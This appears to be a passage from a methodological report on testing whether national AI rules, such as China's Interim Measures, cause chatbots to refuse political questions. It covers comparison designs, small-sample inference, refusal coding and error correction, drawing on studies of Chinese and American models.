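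A related design compares regulated and unregulated products from the same firm. For example, an EU competition law covers Apple's iPhone operating system but not its Mac operating system. Researchers can estimate the rule's effect from the difference between the two products or, preferably, from the difference in how much each changes when the rule begins. This removes the influence of factors that affect the whole company, including its legal advice, finances and willingness to take risks. China's Interim Measures allow this comparison when a developer runs one chatbot for the mainland public and another only for users abroad.

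This comparison works only if the firm would probably have treated the two products alike without the rule. That may not be true if one serves programmers and the other serves schoolchildren. Firms also share models and filters between products to save money, so a rule aimed at one can easily change both. The comparison would then understate the rule's effect and might show none.

### A rule that a government withdraws

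Withdrawal of a rule provides a second test. If refusals rise when the rule takes effect and fall when it is withdrawn, a rival cause would need to appear and disappear on the same two dates, which is much less likely than a coincidence on one date. *Standards of Evidence for Efficacy, Effectiveness, and Scale-up Research in Prevention Science* lists naturally occurring policy reversals among the ways to strengthen a time series, along with comparison locations and a longer record before the policy.

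*Beyond Code* (2025) estimates separate effects for the start and the end of Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023. It compares users of the programming site GitHub in Italy with those in France or Portugal. All three countries share the main EU digital laws, and English is not the primary language in any of them. The study measures the work of software developers, so it does not show whether any model's answers changed. The same design could be used to study answers if a government suspended a content rule while the service stayed online.

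The calculation is a difference-in-differences at each date. In the invented example, suppose the country repeals its rule and sensitive refusals in regulated models fall from 45% to 25%, while those in other models stay at 3%. The result is a 20-point drop, close to the 24-point rise estimated the same way when the rule began.

Behavior often can't return to what it was once the legal pressure ends, or at least not quickly, though this comparison assumes it can. A company may see no reason to pay for retraining or to remove a filter that causes few complaints. It may also expect the rule to come back. When the export order ended, Claude Fable 5 became available again with its new filter, so users regained access but didn't get the old answers. A reversal is therefore strong evidence that a rule had an effect, but the absence of one is weak evidence that it had none.

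### Threats peculiar to AI models

Economists developed these designs for things like wages and insurance coverage, which remain the same kind of thing from one measurement to the next. An AI provider, however, can replace the model behind an unchanged name without telling anyone, so a researcher may unknowingly compare two different models. Querying the service every day is the best protection, because an update then appears as a jump on a particular date, which may be weeks before or after the rule's date. A downloaded open-weight model is also a useful control. Its weights cannot change, so a shift in its measured refusal rate beyond random variation would point to a fault in the measurement.

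New model generations can also distort the comparison, even when companies announce them. Suppose two of the four regulated companies in the example released new models in the month the rule began. Part of the 25-point change could then come from new training data or a different architecture. If the old versions remain available, the researcher can query them before and after the rule began. Any change in an old version's behavior must come from something outside the weights, such as a filter, or from an unannounced update.

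Discarding the new versions would be a mistake, though, because a company may comply by training a new model, in which case the rule takes effect through the release. Documents that show why the company changed its training would then help more than additional measurements.

Early compliance violates the assumption that a rule has no effect before its legal date. Suppose the regulated models refused 10% of sensitive prompts before anyone had heard of the rule, 20% after their developers began preparing for it, and 45% once it applied. The full change is 35 points, but a study that starts just before the legal date would find only 25. Ortiz-Villavicencio and Sant'Anna advise adjusting the treatment date when a government announces a policy in advance. For the Interim Measures, that could mean starting from the April 2023 draft.

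This solution depends on knowing when companies began to prepare. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) explains that if regulated models start to diverge from the others before the legal date, the divergence may reflect anticipation, trends that were never parallel, or both. Anticipation suggests that the estimate is too small, while an existing drift in the same direction suggests that it is too large. Dated evidence from inside companies, such as a leaked instruction to prepare for a security assessment, could distinguish between the two.

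If every developer becomes more cautious for reasons unrelated to the rule, the researcher should subtract the change in the comparison group. But if the rule itself changed that group, subtracting the change removes some or all of the rule's effect from the estimate. Suppose the foreign companies in the example wanted to sell in the regulated country and adopted its restrictions worldwide, so that their refusal rate rose from 2% to 22% instead of to 3%. Difference-in-differences would give 25 − 20 = 5 points, although the rule had changed both groups substantially.

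The June 2026 export order on Anthropic's models is a real example of this problem. Because Anthropic cut off Americans too, a comparison of foreign and American users would have shown no difference in access. Researchers can look for a comparison group that the rule could hardly have affected, such as model weights downloaded before the rule's first draft. They can also examine each group separately before calculating the difference between them, since a sudden jump in both on the same day may mean the comparison group was affected too.

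### Inference with few models

Even a well-designed comparison may rest on four or five regulated models, and the usual statistical tests work badly with so few. Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025), in *Inference with few treated units*, simulated studies with 100 untreated units in which the treatment had no effect. A standard test that should wrongly report an effect 5% of the time did so 84% of the time with one treated unit and 15% of the time with five. A single treated unit gives no indication of how much treated units vary, so the standard formula greatly understates the uncertainty.

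An alternative is randomization inference, in which the researcher pretends that a different set of models was under the rule, recalculates the estimate, and repeats this for every possible set. The one-sided p-value is the share of all assignments, including the real one, that give an estimate at least as large as the real estimate. For G models of which G₁ are regulated, *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) gives the number of assignments as G! / (G₁! (G − G₁)!). With four regulated models out of eight, there are 70 assignments. The smallest possible p-value is then 1/70, or about 0.014, which occurs when the real assignment gives the largest estimate.

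| Regulated models out of eight | Possible assignments | Smallest one-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 28 | 0.036 |
| 3 | 56 | 0.018 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.014 |

With one regulated model, the result cannot pass the usual 0.05 threshold, however large the change, unless there are at least 19 comparison models. Hagemann (2018) reports in *Placebo inference on treatment effects when the number of clusters is small* that a test of this type performs well with as few as three treated and three untreated groups. Six models can be split into three treated and three untreated in 20 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is exactly 0.05.

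Testing with more prompts does not solve this problem. Sending 100,000 questions to one regulated model would measure its refusal rate very precisely, but the rate could still have changed because the company hired a new safety team. As Roth and colleagues explain, an influence shared by a whole group does not average out when researchers add observations within the group. All of one model's answers come from the same weights and the same company. Extra prompts therefore reduce the error in measuring each model, but they don't show how much models change without a rule.

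Liu and colleagues sent four Chinese and four American models 58 political requests and 58 harmful but nonpolitical requests of similar severity. The gap in refusals between Chinese and American models was 18.4 points wider for the political requests. Randomization inference gave a p-value of 0.243, since 17 of the 70 possible ways to label four models Chinese and four American produced a result at least as large. The estimate also depended heavily on which models were included, falling to −0.9 points without GPT-4o and Gemini. This evidence is far too weak to establish that the Chinese models as a group were distinctively reluctant to answer political requests, whatever the cause.

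Their comparison is a difference-in-differences across types of prompt, with no data from before the rule, so it can't separate differences that already existed from those that appeared later. In the invented example, the gap between regulated and other models after the rule is 42 points on sensitive prompts and 6 on placebo prompts, a difference of 36. Before the rule, the gaps were 18 and 3 points, a difference of 15, so only 21 of the 36 points appeared after the rule did.

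Liu and colleagues describe their randomization test as exact by construction. It would be exact if models had been randomly assigned to be Chinese or American. *Cluster-Robust Inference* warns that such tests are not always exact. The guarantee can fail when treatment is not random or when treated groups differ systematically from the others, and Chinese and American models differ in many ways. Roth and colleagues still consider the test a useful benchmark, because a result that fails even under the assumption of random assignment is not strong evidence without other strong assumptions.

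Relabeling also cannot separate the effect of a national law from everything else that happened in the country during the same months, since all four Chinese models were exposed to both. On a strict view, there is only one treated unit. Roth and colleagues discuss a similar problem in a comparison of employment in New Jersey and Pennsylvania after New Jersey raised its minimum wage. One option they describe is to accept that there are only two states and treat any other event in either state as a departure from parallel trends. The researcher then asks how large that departure would have to be to explain the result. For national AI rules, this seems more honest than reporting a p-value that assumes eight models are interchangeable.

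A long record can partly make up for a shortage of models. A researcher who has measured one regulated model every week can compare the change in the week of the rule with the changes in all the other weeks. If there are 50 weekly changes and the largest falls in the week of the rule, the p-value is 0.02. This test assumes that the weeks are comparable, which is doubtful if the model received its only major update in the week of the rule.

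### Manipulating the prompt and manipulating the rule

Some of the most precise experiments on refusals avoid these problems by testing one model at a time. Liu and colleagues wrote matched requests, such as the petition that Kimi would help with in Canada but not in China, in which only the city names and the word for the government changed. A difference in refusals between the versions must therefore come from the change of place. A third version named an invented place, which helps to show whether a model is reacting to China or to any mention of a city.

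This is a true experiment, but it manipulates the prompt, so it can show what a model reacts to but not why. A regulator's demand, censored training data and a developer's own caution could each produce the same result. To isolate the rule's effect, a study would have to vary the rule while holding the model's other influences constant.

Researchers usually cannot vary a law themselves, so they depend on governments adopting, delaying or repealing one. These legal changes combine well with experiments that vary the prompt. Two prompts that differ only in whether the rule covers them make a good pair, with the covered prompt as the sensitive one and the other as the placebo. If comparison models are available, sending the same pairs before and after a legal change turns the prompt experiment into a triple difference.

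### A graded scale of evidence

The designs give a four-grade scale in which each grade includes the requirements of the ones before it. A jump in refusals on the day a law takes effect is therefore weak evidence that the law caused it if the model also began refusing tasks the law doesn't cover, such as fixing spreadsheets.

| Finding | Causes it makes less likely | Causes that remain |
|---|---|---|
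| 1. Regulated models behave differently from others | Chance, if there are enough models | Training data, market demand, company policy, limited capability |
| 2. The difference matches the rule's content | General caution, technical weakness | Censored training data, older laws, company policy on the same subjects |
| 3. The change appears at the rule's date | Fixed influences, including older laws and long-standing habits of the company | A new model generation, a political event or another reform at the same time |
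| 4. The change reverses when the rule goes | A single event that happened to coincide with the rule | A cause that began and ended with the rule, such as a political crisis that prompted it |

The invented example reaches grade 3 while the rule is in force, because most of the change is specific to sensitive prompts and appears after the rule takes effect. It reaches grade 4 only if the fall after repeal is also specific to those prompts. A real study with the same figures would be less convincing if the companies had released new models that month, so the grade should describe the finding, and the researcher should report threats to validity separately.

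The grades measure how well a study excludes other causes, so a low grade does not mean that a rule had little effect. Studies of a law that changed every model in the world before its official date might never get past grade 2. Comparing a model released before a rule with models released after it is not enough on its own to reach grade 3. Pan and Xu acknowledge, for example, that ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain why it refused less. No study of the Interim Measures can reach grade 4 yet, because they are still in force.

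## Collecting and coding the model's answers

A well-chosen comparison can still give a false result if the researcher collects or codes the two sets of answers differently. Coding means assigning each answer to a category, such as full answer, deflection or refusal. Errors that affect both sets equally usually make a real difference look smaller, while errors that affect one set more can make the two look different when they are not.

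### Choosing the prompts

Researchers should take prompts from a source that doesn't depend on how the tested models behave. Trying questions on a model and keeping only the ones it refuses builds in a false result. Suppose a model refuses each of 200 questions half the time, at random. A researcher who keeps the 100 or so that it refused on the first try starts with a refusal rate of 100%, and the next round will give about 50%. If a government repealed a rule between the two rounds, the drop would look like an effect of the repeal.

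Pan and Xu avoided this by writing their 145 questions in June 2023 from three outside lists. The lists cover events that earlier research had found censored on Chinese social media, events in Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. Noels and colleagues selected 2,371 political figures from a database of 88,937 famous people. They required each person to have a Wikipedia article in all six official UN languages. This requirement makes it likely that a model knows the person, but it also excludes obscure dissidents, whom a censor may especially want to hide, and it left only 57 figures born in China.

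In *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues used news outlets, reports and conversations with people from the countries concerned to gather 1,118 statements and questions that they expected to trigger moderation. A list like this finds restrictions efficiently, but the average restriction rate depends on how provocative the chosen prompts are, so it is a poor guide to how often ordinary users meet a restriction.

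Placebo prompts need as much care as sensitive ones. Pan and Xu chose their 30 less sensitive questions by judgment, then searched for each topic on Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine, to confirm that information was available. The topics include Xi Jinping and the novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, which are far better known than many of the sensitive subjects, such as Liu Feiyue, the founder of a rights website. A weak model might therefore do worse on the sensitive questions because it has less information about them. A closer match for Liu would be an equally obscure activist in India.

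The placebo prompt should also match the wording of the sensitive prompt, including any political label. One of the 145 questions asks about "the pro-democracy activist Ai Weiwei", and Pan and Xu acknowledge that calling him an artist might change the result.

### Translation

A translated prompt can differ from the original in more than language. In Pan and Xu's list, one question refers to the "June Fourth incident" in Chinese and the "1989 Tiananmen Square protests and massacre" in English. Another refers to the Republic of China in Chinese and to Taiwan in English. These differences matter when a researcher compares one model's refusals in Chinese and English, because the wording changes along with the language, but not when two models receive the same Chinese prompt.

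Lipphardt and colleagues wrote their prompts in English, machine-translated them into 12 other languages and asked 12 native speakers to check the results, which needed only minor edits. Besides checking for errors of meaning, native speakers should judge whether the translation is as blunt as the original, since a politer version might get a fuller answer from the model.

A hundred Chinese characters hold much more information than a hundred English letters, so comparing raw character counts would make Chinese answers look evasive. Pan and Xu therefore translated the English answers into Chinese with GPT-4o. Human reviewers checked a 5% sample and found every translation in it accurate.

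### Temperature and model version

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its next word. At zero, the model gives nearly the same answer every time, which makes results easier to reproduce. But a model that refuses a question 40% of the time under normal settings might always or never refuse it at zero. Default settings are closer to what users experience, but they differ between models. Pan and Xu, for example, ran BaiChuan at 0.3 and ChatGLM at 0.8, so temperature could explain part of any difference between the two. They tested several other models at more than one temperature, which shows whether temperature affects the results.

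The researcher also needs to record which model answered. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) raises the problem of silent updates, which can make this impossible. Other changes are visible, as when Meta's public chatbot switched from Llama 3.0 to Llama 3.1 during the data collection for *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025). The older model gave 15 of the chatbot's 222 answers. If a researcher asked all the sensitive questions before the placebo questions, a switch like this could look like a difference between topics. Sending the prompts in random order prevents that.

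Many system prompts include the current date, which creates another problem for before-and-after tests. *Dating the Model* (2026) found that changing the date altered models' scores even on questions whose answers do not depend on it. The study measured performance on tasks such as mathematics and translation, so the size of any effect on refusals is unknown. A researcher who controls the system prompt can keep the date fixed, or vary it to see whether the refusal rate changes.

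### Developer interface or consumer app

A researcher can query a model through its API, which lets software send requests directly, or through the public app. The API is cheaper and gives more control. Most studies of refusals use it, including those by Pan and Xu and by Lipphardt and colleagues.

A model can give different answers through its API and its chatbot app. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points lower in the apps on average, and the gap reached 28.4 points for one model on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user. On a test of social bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API but lower in the app.

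When Wang and colleagues added publicly circulated versions of the companies' system prompts to their API requests, the average absolute gap between app and API results only fell from 6.5 to 6.4 points. None of their tests measured political refusals, and they could not confirm that each app ran the same model as the API. Still, researchers who test one company's model through its API and another's through its app could easily mistake an effect of the access method for a difference in policy.

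Their precautions are worth copying when testing an app. They used new accounts with the same subscription, turned off memory and chat history, opened a fresh browser profile for each trial and sent matching requests within seconds of each other. They also sent at most 150 queries every three hours. At that pace, asking 145 questions 100 times each would take about 12 days. Companies' terms of service may forbid automated use of their apps.

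The choice between the app and the API should depend on the claim. A claim about what users experience requires the app, because a researcher can see a provider delete a conversation or suspend an account only there. The API is enough for a claim about how the model itself responds, if the researcher adds nothing unusual. Lipphardt and colleagues kept the default settings to reflect what most users encounter, but they also told each model, "You are an expert at responding to statements." Ordinary users do not send that instruction, and it could change how readily a model engages with a provocative claim.

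### Ways of coding an answer

The simplest method is a keyword list, which counts an answer as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I cannot". Anyone can inspect the list and get the same result from the same answers years later. However, models often decline in other words, which the list misses. For *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), human coders read 200 answers from 32 models and found 94 refusals. The study then compared their decisions with those of a keyword list and a judge, in this case a language model that its developers had fine-tuned to recognize refusals.

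| Method | Refusals found, out of 94 | Other answers wrongly counted, out of 106 | Refusal rate reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human consensus | 94 | 0 | 47% |
| Keyword list | 53 | 4 | 28.5% |
| Trained judge | 87 | 13 | 50% |

A keyword list can count too many refusals. The one in *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) included ethics disclaimers and warnings about misuse, and it counted more refusals than human coders did. Such a list would count an answer as a refusal even if it gave a warning and then helped in full.

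Pan and Xu reduced this error by counting a reply as a refusal only if it contained a listed phrase and was under 100 characters. Their method agreed with human and model evaluations more than 90% of the time. It would miss one Chinese model's reply that no official information identified Wei Jingsheng as a democracy activist, because that reply contains none of the phrases. They caught such replies by separately measuring accuracy, which they based on the facts a correct answer must include. For instance, an answer about Gao Yu had to state that she is a journalist who was arrested.

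Human coders are the usual standard for judging other methods, but they agree much less about partial answers than about refusals. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), two coders agreed on 97% of refusals but only 49% of partial refusals. Written rules for difficult cases help. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts a vague reply with no substance as a refusal and a request for clarification as ambiguous.

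A general-purpose language model can apply rules like these to hundreds of thousands of answers, but it can also misapply them. Noels and colleagues list a reply from Gemini that their model judge coded as a refusal, although Gemini had only pointed out that there were two famous people called Michael Collins. A majority vote among several judges gives less protection than it seems to. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models made such similar mistakes that they were equivalent to about two independent judges. Those models were classifying how pairs of sentences relate, so the figure for refusals may differ.

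A classifier trained to detect refusals is often better than a keyword list. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), the classifier WildGuard matched the human consensus on 96.3% of answers, compared with 90.0% for phrase matching. Those figures exclude answers on which the human coders disagreed, which are probably the hardest to classify. A classifier also reproduces the definition of refusal used in its training examples, and this can matter more than its accuracy.

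### A disagreement about soft moderation

Lipphardt and colleagues collected over 700,000 answers from 15 models, mainly to compare countries and languages. They separated hard moderation, a complete refusal, from soft moderation, which includes evasive answers, heavy disclaimers, missing details and false information. They then coded soft moderation in three ways. Their own classifier flagged it in 53.92% of answers, Gemini in 15.72%, and a version of ChatGPT in 16.68%.

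The researchers argue that the commercial judges miss many cases of moderation because they are themselves biased toward safe, neutral language. For example, when a prompt claimed that gay people are a burden to society, Gemini replied that it strongly disagreed and explained why, starting with the point that all people deserve respect. Both commercial judges coded this reply as unmoderated, but the researchers' classifier coded it as moderated. The researchers think the user wanted agreement rather than a debate, and that the neutral reply was a way of refusing to engage with the hateful opinion.

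Counting Gemini's reply as moderation makes the term too broad for a test of legal rules. Gemini responded directly to the claim and withheld no information, so its reply was neither a refusal nor a deflection. The prompt also contained no question, so it is hard to say what a full answer would have been. A model could disagree with a hateful statement in the same way whether or not a law required it to suppress anything.

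The training data probably widened the gap. The researchers built most of it by writing 102 unsafe prompts and 102 safe ones, such as a remark about sunny weather, and generating 100 replies to each with GPT-3.5. They used the replies to unsafe prompts as examples of soft moderation and the replies to safe prompts as examples without it. A classifier could do well on this data by recognizing controversial subjects or a disapproving tone, without learning to detect whether a reply withholds anything. Its 98.7% accuracy on test examples from the same collection does not rule this out.

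Results for WizardLM, the researchers' uncensored baseline model, suggest the same thing. Their classifier labeled 13.16% of WizardLM's answers as soft moderation, while Gemini labeled 19.78% and ChatGPT 42.08%. The researchers explain that the model tends to go along with hateful statements, and that the two commercial judges treat such answers as objectionable and mislabel them as moderated. That would be an error by the commercial judges, but the researchers' classifier would also be expected to give a low figure if it responds mainly to disapproval.

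Two human coders examined more than 12,000 classifications and found that the custom classifier detected soft moderation accurately in 91% of cases. This is good evidence that the classifier applies the researchers' definition, but not that the definition suits another purpose. The 54% and 16% figures therefore partly measure different things, and the true rate of withholding may lie outside that range. A study of a legal rule should use separate codes for disagreeing with the user, adding a warning and leaving out requested facts, because a rule might change only one of these.

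### Correcting for coding errors

Once the definition is settled, a researcher can correct for mistakes in applying it. This requires two figures, which come from comparing the automatic codes with human codes on a sample of answers. Sensitivity is the share of real refusals that the method detects. Specificity is the share of other answers that it correctly leaves out. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that epidemiologists have long used for imperfect medical tests:

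True rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a keyword list flags 30% of the answers from each of two models as refusals, with a specificity of 95% for both. The first model apologizes in standard phrases, so the list detects 90% of its refusals. The second uses more varied wording, so the list detects only 70%.

First model: (0.30 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.25 / 0.85, or about 29%.

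Second model: (0.30 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.25 / 0.65, or about 38%.

The models' true refusal rates differ by nine points, even though the observed rates are equal. The same errors can also make equal refusal rates look different. If both models really refused 40% of prompts, the list would give rates of 39% for the first and 31% for the second. A before-and-after test is equally vulnerable to these errors, because a company that rewords its model's standard refusal may appear to have made the model more open.

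The human-coded sample must include answers from every model and every period, because applying one correction to all models can give wrong results. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) used language models to judge whether two other models had answered exam questions correctly. On biology questions, one judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.38 for one model but only 1.09 for the other, where a sum of 1 is no better than guessing. In the harder of the two subjects tested, a shared correction confidently identified the wrong model as the better one.

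The correction adds its own uncertainty. Suppose people code 100 refusals and 100 other answers from each model in the example above. Lee and colleagues' variance formula then gives a margin of about 7 points either side of the second model's 38% rate. The nine-point gap between the models could be anywhere from about 1 to 17 points, even with an unlimited number of automatically coded answers.

### Why repeated answers are not independent evidence

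Models can respond differently to the same prompt, so researchers often send each prompt many times. Pan and Xu aimed for 100 answers to each of their 145 questions, or 14,500 per model. Repeated answers to the same question are not independent evidence of how a model handles Chinese politics, because a model that refuses a question about Liu Xiaobo once will probably refuse it again.

The within-prompt correlation, ρ, measures this tendency. It is 0 if answers to the same prompt are no more alike than answers to different prompts, and 1 if the model always treats a given prompt the same way. With R answers to each prompt, the effective sample size is:

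Effective sample size = total answers / (1 + (R − 1) × ρ)

If ρ is 0.8, the result is 14,500 / (1 + 99 × 0.8) = 14,500 / 80.2, or about 181. A researcher who treated the answers as independent would calculate a margin of error about nine times too small.

The assumed correlation of 0.8 is realistic. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 16 models 99 programming problems, five times each, and measured correlations from 0.59 to 0.95. Some published studies have treated correlated answers as independent. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy in Gemini models, did this with 8,830 answers and then disclosed that they were equivalent to about 1,716 independent ones. Pan and Xu's regression avoids the problem by using the prompt as the unit of analysis, which gives 145 observations per model.

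More repeats barely help. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) points out that repeated answers to one item can never provide more information than 1/ρ independent answers. When ρ is 0.8, the limit is 1.25 independent answers per prompt, or 181 for the whole set. Ten repeats per prompt give 177, so the other 90 add only about four. Spending the money on new prompts would be much better.

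Repeating prompts helps more if the researcher cares only about the prompts on the list. For a model that refuses 36% of the time, roughly DeepSeek's rate in Pan and Xu's study, and with ρ at 0.8, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points for Chinese political questions in general but only about 0.4 points for the study's 145 questions. With repeats, a researcher can therefore show precisely that a model's treatment of a fixed list has changed, but still not know how far the change extends to other questions.

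For a before-and-after test, the researcher should subtract each prompt's earlier refusal rate from its later one and analyze the 145 changes. This removes the lasting differences between easy and sensitive prompts. *Who Gets Named* (2026) similarly recommends comparing models within each prompt when they answer the same prompts, and says that applying the formula above would make the comparison look less precise than it is.

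Even answers to different prompts may not be independent. About 20 of Pan and Xu's questions concern Hong Kong, and a single new filter could affect all of them. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors for related questions, which allow for correlation between answers within a group.

### What to archive for a later test

Nobody can go back and query a model that a company has withdrawn. A before-and-after test of a future rule will often depend on answers that someone saved for another reason, so a useful archive should contain:

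- every prompt and translation, word for word, with the order in which the researcher sent them
- the complete answer, including error messages and any text that appeared before the service removed it
- the date, time, model name and version, access route, account type and country
- the temperature, system prompt, and search and filter settings, as far as the researcher can see them
- the human codes, the coding rules, and the keyword list or judge that produced the automatic codes
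- for a downloadable model, a copy of the weights or a digital fingerprint that identifies them

The complete answers matter most because later researchers can code them again. They should code the old and new answers together, using the same method. If they reuse the original codes and apply a newer judge only to the new answers, a change in the judge could look like a change in the model. Keeping some prompts private until the second round is also sensible, in case a developer trains its model on the published ones.

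Several public archives already meet part of this standard. Pan and Xu's prompts and data are on Harvard Dataverse, Noels and colleagues have released theirs on Hugging Face, and the answers Lipphardt and colleagues collected are on Zenodo. Each archive mainly records how models answered at one point in time. Pan and Xu collected answers in both 2023 and 2025, but from different Chinese models.

Other collections follow models over time. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) covers 12 models and over 12,000 questions across more than 100 days. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) provides 16,500 dated responses from five models over 30 days, including the days when the chat products changed. Its responses are scores and short comments on American politics, though, so it would be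 of little use for studying how models withhold information.

*ShareChat* (2025) contains conversations that users of five chatbots, none of them Chinese, chose to make public. Its ChatGPT conversations run from May 2023 to August 2025, a period that includes many legal changes, but its Claude conversations have no dates. Users also ask different questions from one month to the next, so a change in the refusal rate could come from the questions rather than the model.

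None of these archives contains answers from the same Chinese service to the same sensitive prompts before and after a rule took effect. Pan and Xu's 2023 answers are the most promising starting point. A researcher could send the 145 questions to Ernie Bot again and compare the answers, although the new ones would come from a different model, after several years of other changes.

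## Chinese rules and political refusals

In a study published in *PNAS Nexus* in February 2026, Pan and Xu compare four Chinese models with five American ones. The models' answers are some of the most direct evidence that Chinese models withhold political information, and Pan and Xu suspect that regulation is a reason.

When the 145 questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models, three versions of GPT and two of Llama 2, refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

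This gap is unlikely to be due to chance. There are 126 ways to label four of the nine models Chinese, and only the real labels pick out the four models with the highest refusal rates, so the p-value is 1/126, or about 0.008. The result is weaker if the GPT models count as one family and the Llama models as another, because there are then only 15 ways to choose four families out of six, which gives a p-value of 0.067.

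The subjects of the refusals also fit the rule fairly well. According to Pan and Xu's supplement, BaiChuan refused most often on democratic movements, such as the 1989 protests, followed by ethnic issues and local unrest. It rarely refused questions about Chinese leaders, government policies or historical events. The other Chinese models followed a similar order. The Interim Measures prohibit inciting subversion or separatism, so a company trying to comply would probably be most careful with the subjects that were refused most often.

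### Shorter and less accurate answers

A model can withhold information without refusing, so Pan and Xu also measured the length of the answers. They report that Chinese models gave shorter answers on average, even after excluding refusals. This difference depends heavily on GPT-4o, whose answers were about twice as long as any other model's. ChatGLM and DeepSeek gave longer answers than GPT-4.

Comparing each model with itself is more informative. The table shows average answer length in characters, excluding refusals, at the lowest temperature Pan and Xu tested. The figures come from their supplement.

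| Model | 30 less sensitive questions | All 145 questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 422 | 337 | −20% |
| Ernie Bot | 321 | 246 | −23% |
| DeepSeek | 602 | 425 | −29% |
| ChatGLM | 457 | 447 | −2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 550 | 513 | −7% |
| GPT-4 | 413 | 382 | −8% |
| GPT-4o | 1,102 | 965 | −12% |
| Llama 2 | 322 | 318 | −1% |

Some drop in answer length is expected, because there is more to say about Mao Zedong than about a village protest. The drop for the GPT models is a rough estimate of how large it should be. BaiChuan, Ernie Bot and DeepSeek shortened their answers much more, which suggests that they withheld information even when they answered. The full list includes the 30 less sensitive questions, so comparing those 30 with only the sensitive questions must show an even larger drop.

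The accuracy results are less consistent. Pan and Xu counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it left out the key facts. DeepSeek gave such answers about 22% of the time, and Ernie Bot's rate was about 12 percentage points above GPT-3.5's. BaiChuan and ChatGLM had rates of about 8%, within the GPT models' range of 6% to 10%. The finding that Chinese models are less accurate therefore comes only from DeepSeek and Ernie Bot.

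Some of the inaccurate answers look deliberate. When Pan and Xu asked about internet censorship in China, one Chinese model omitted the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites, and answered that the government manages the internet "in accordance with the law". But they acknowledge that a model may also give a wrong answer because its training data contained little information about the subject.

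### What the English and low-sensitivity tests rule out

Pan and Xu tested in two ways whether something other than regulation could explain the refusals. In one test, they repeated the questions in English for every model except Ernie Bot. If Chinese-language training text were the main cause, they reasoned, models should refuse much more often in Chinese. Models did refuse more in Chinese, but the difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models.

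This makes it less likely that the refusals come only from associations that a Chinese prompt brings out. Training data could still explain them, because what a model learns from Chinese text can also affect its English answers. The finding also isn't specific evidence for regulation as the cause, because a company worried about mainland users might restrict Chinese answers more tightly than English ones or train the same refusals into both.

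The other test used the 30 less sensitive questions. The gap was smaller there, which makes general caution, weak technology and a different style of product less likely as the main cause. The main cause could still be anything that affects sensitive subjects in particular, including older censorship laws, a company's own political caution and gaps in the training data.

Training data is an especially serious problem for this test, because Pan and Xu kept only topics they could find on Baidu. A model trained on the censored Chinese internet would do better on those 30 questions even if its developer had never heard of the Interim Measures.

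Pan and Xu conclude that the alternatives cannot fully explain the gap and that their conjecture about regulation "remains valid". That is a fair summary if it means only that the tests did not rule out the conjecture. They state that the study "does not establish a causal linkage between regulatory pressures and censorship behaviors". But they define censorship as content restrictions that a government compels companies to carry out, so calling a refusal censorship assumes the cause that the study could not establish.

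### One model from before the rules

Pan and Xu also compared the models by release date. ChatGLM was the only Chinese model based on a version from before August 15, 2023, when the Interim Measures took effect, and it refused least. American models released before and after that date differed little. Researchers would look for this pattern in a difference-in-differences study, but the "before" group for China has only one model.

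Even if release dates were unrelated to refusals, ChatGLM would have had a one in four chance of having the lowest refusal rate among the four Chinese models. Its academic origins, which Pan and Xu mention, are another plausible reason for its low rate. Refusal rates also didn't rise steadily among the later models, since DeepSeek in 2025 refused much less often than BaiChuan in 2023.

Answers from several Chinese models released in early 2023 would make a much better "before" group. Later versions of ChatGLM would also help. If they refused about as often as Ernie Bot, ChatGLM's academic origins would be a less convincing explanation for the earlier version's low refusal rate, although the versions would also differ in other ways.

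### Changing only the place

Liu and colleagues avoided many of these problems with matched requests in which an ordinary citizen wanted help with a lawful, nonviolent activity. One request concerned a pension reform in Chengdu and Xi'an, and its other versions replaced those cities with Paris and Toulouse or with the invented towns of Ashford and Northgate.

The experiment covered 18 policies, including minimum wages, election procedures and rules on protest. Half of the requests asked for help organizing other people, through petitions, strikes, boycotts and similar actions, and the other half asked for help writing an opinion piece alone. Half of all the requests supported the government's policy and half opposed it. Each model received 216 political prompts in English, and the table shows how often the models refused.

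| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese: Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max, Kimi K2.6 | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American: GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

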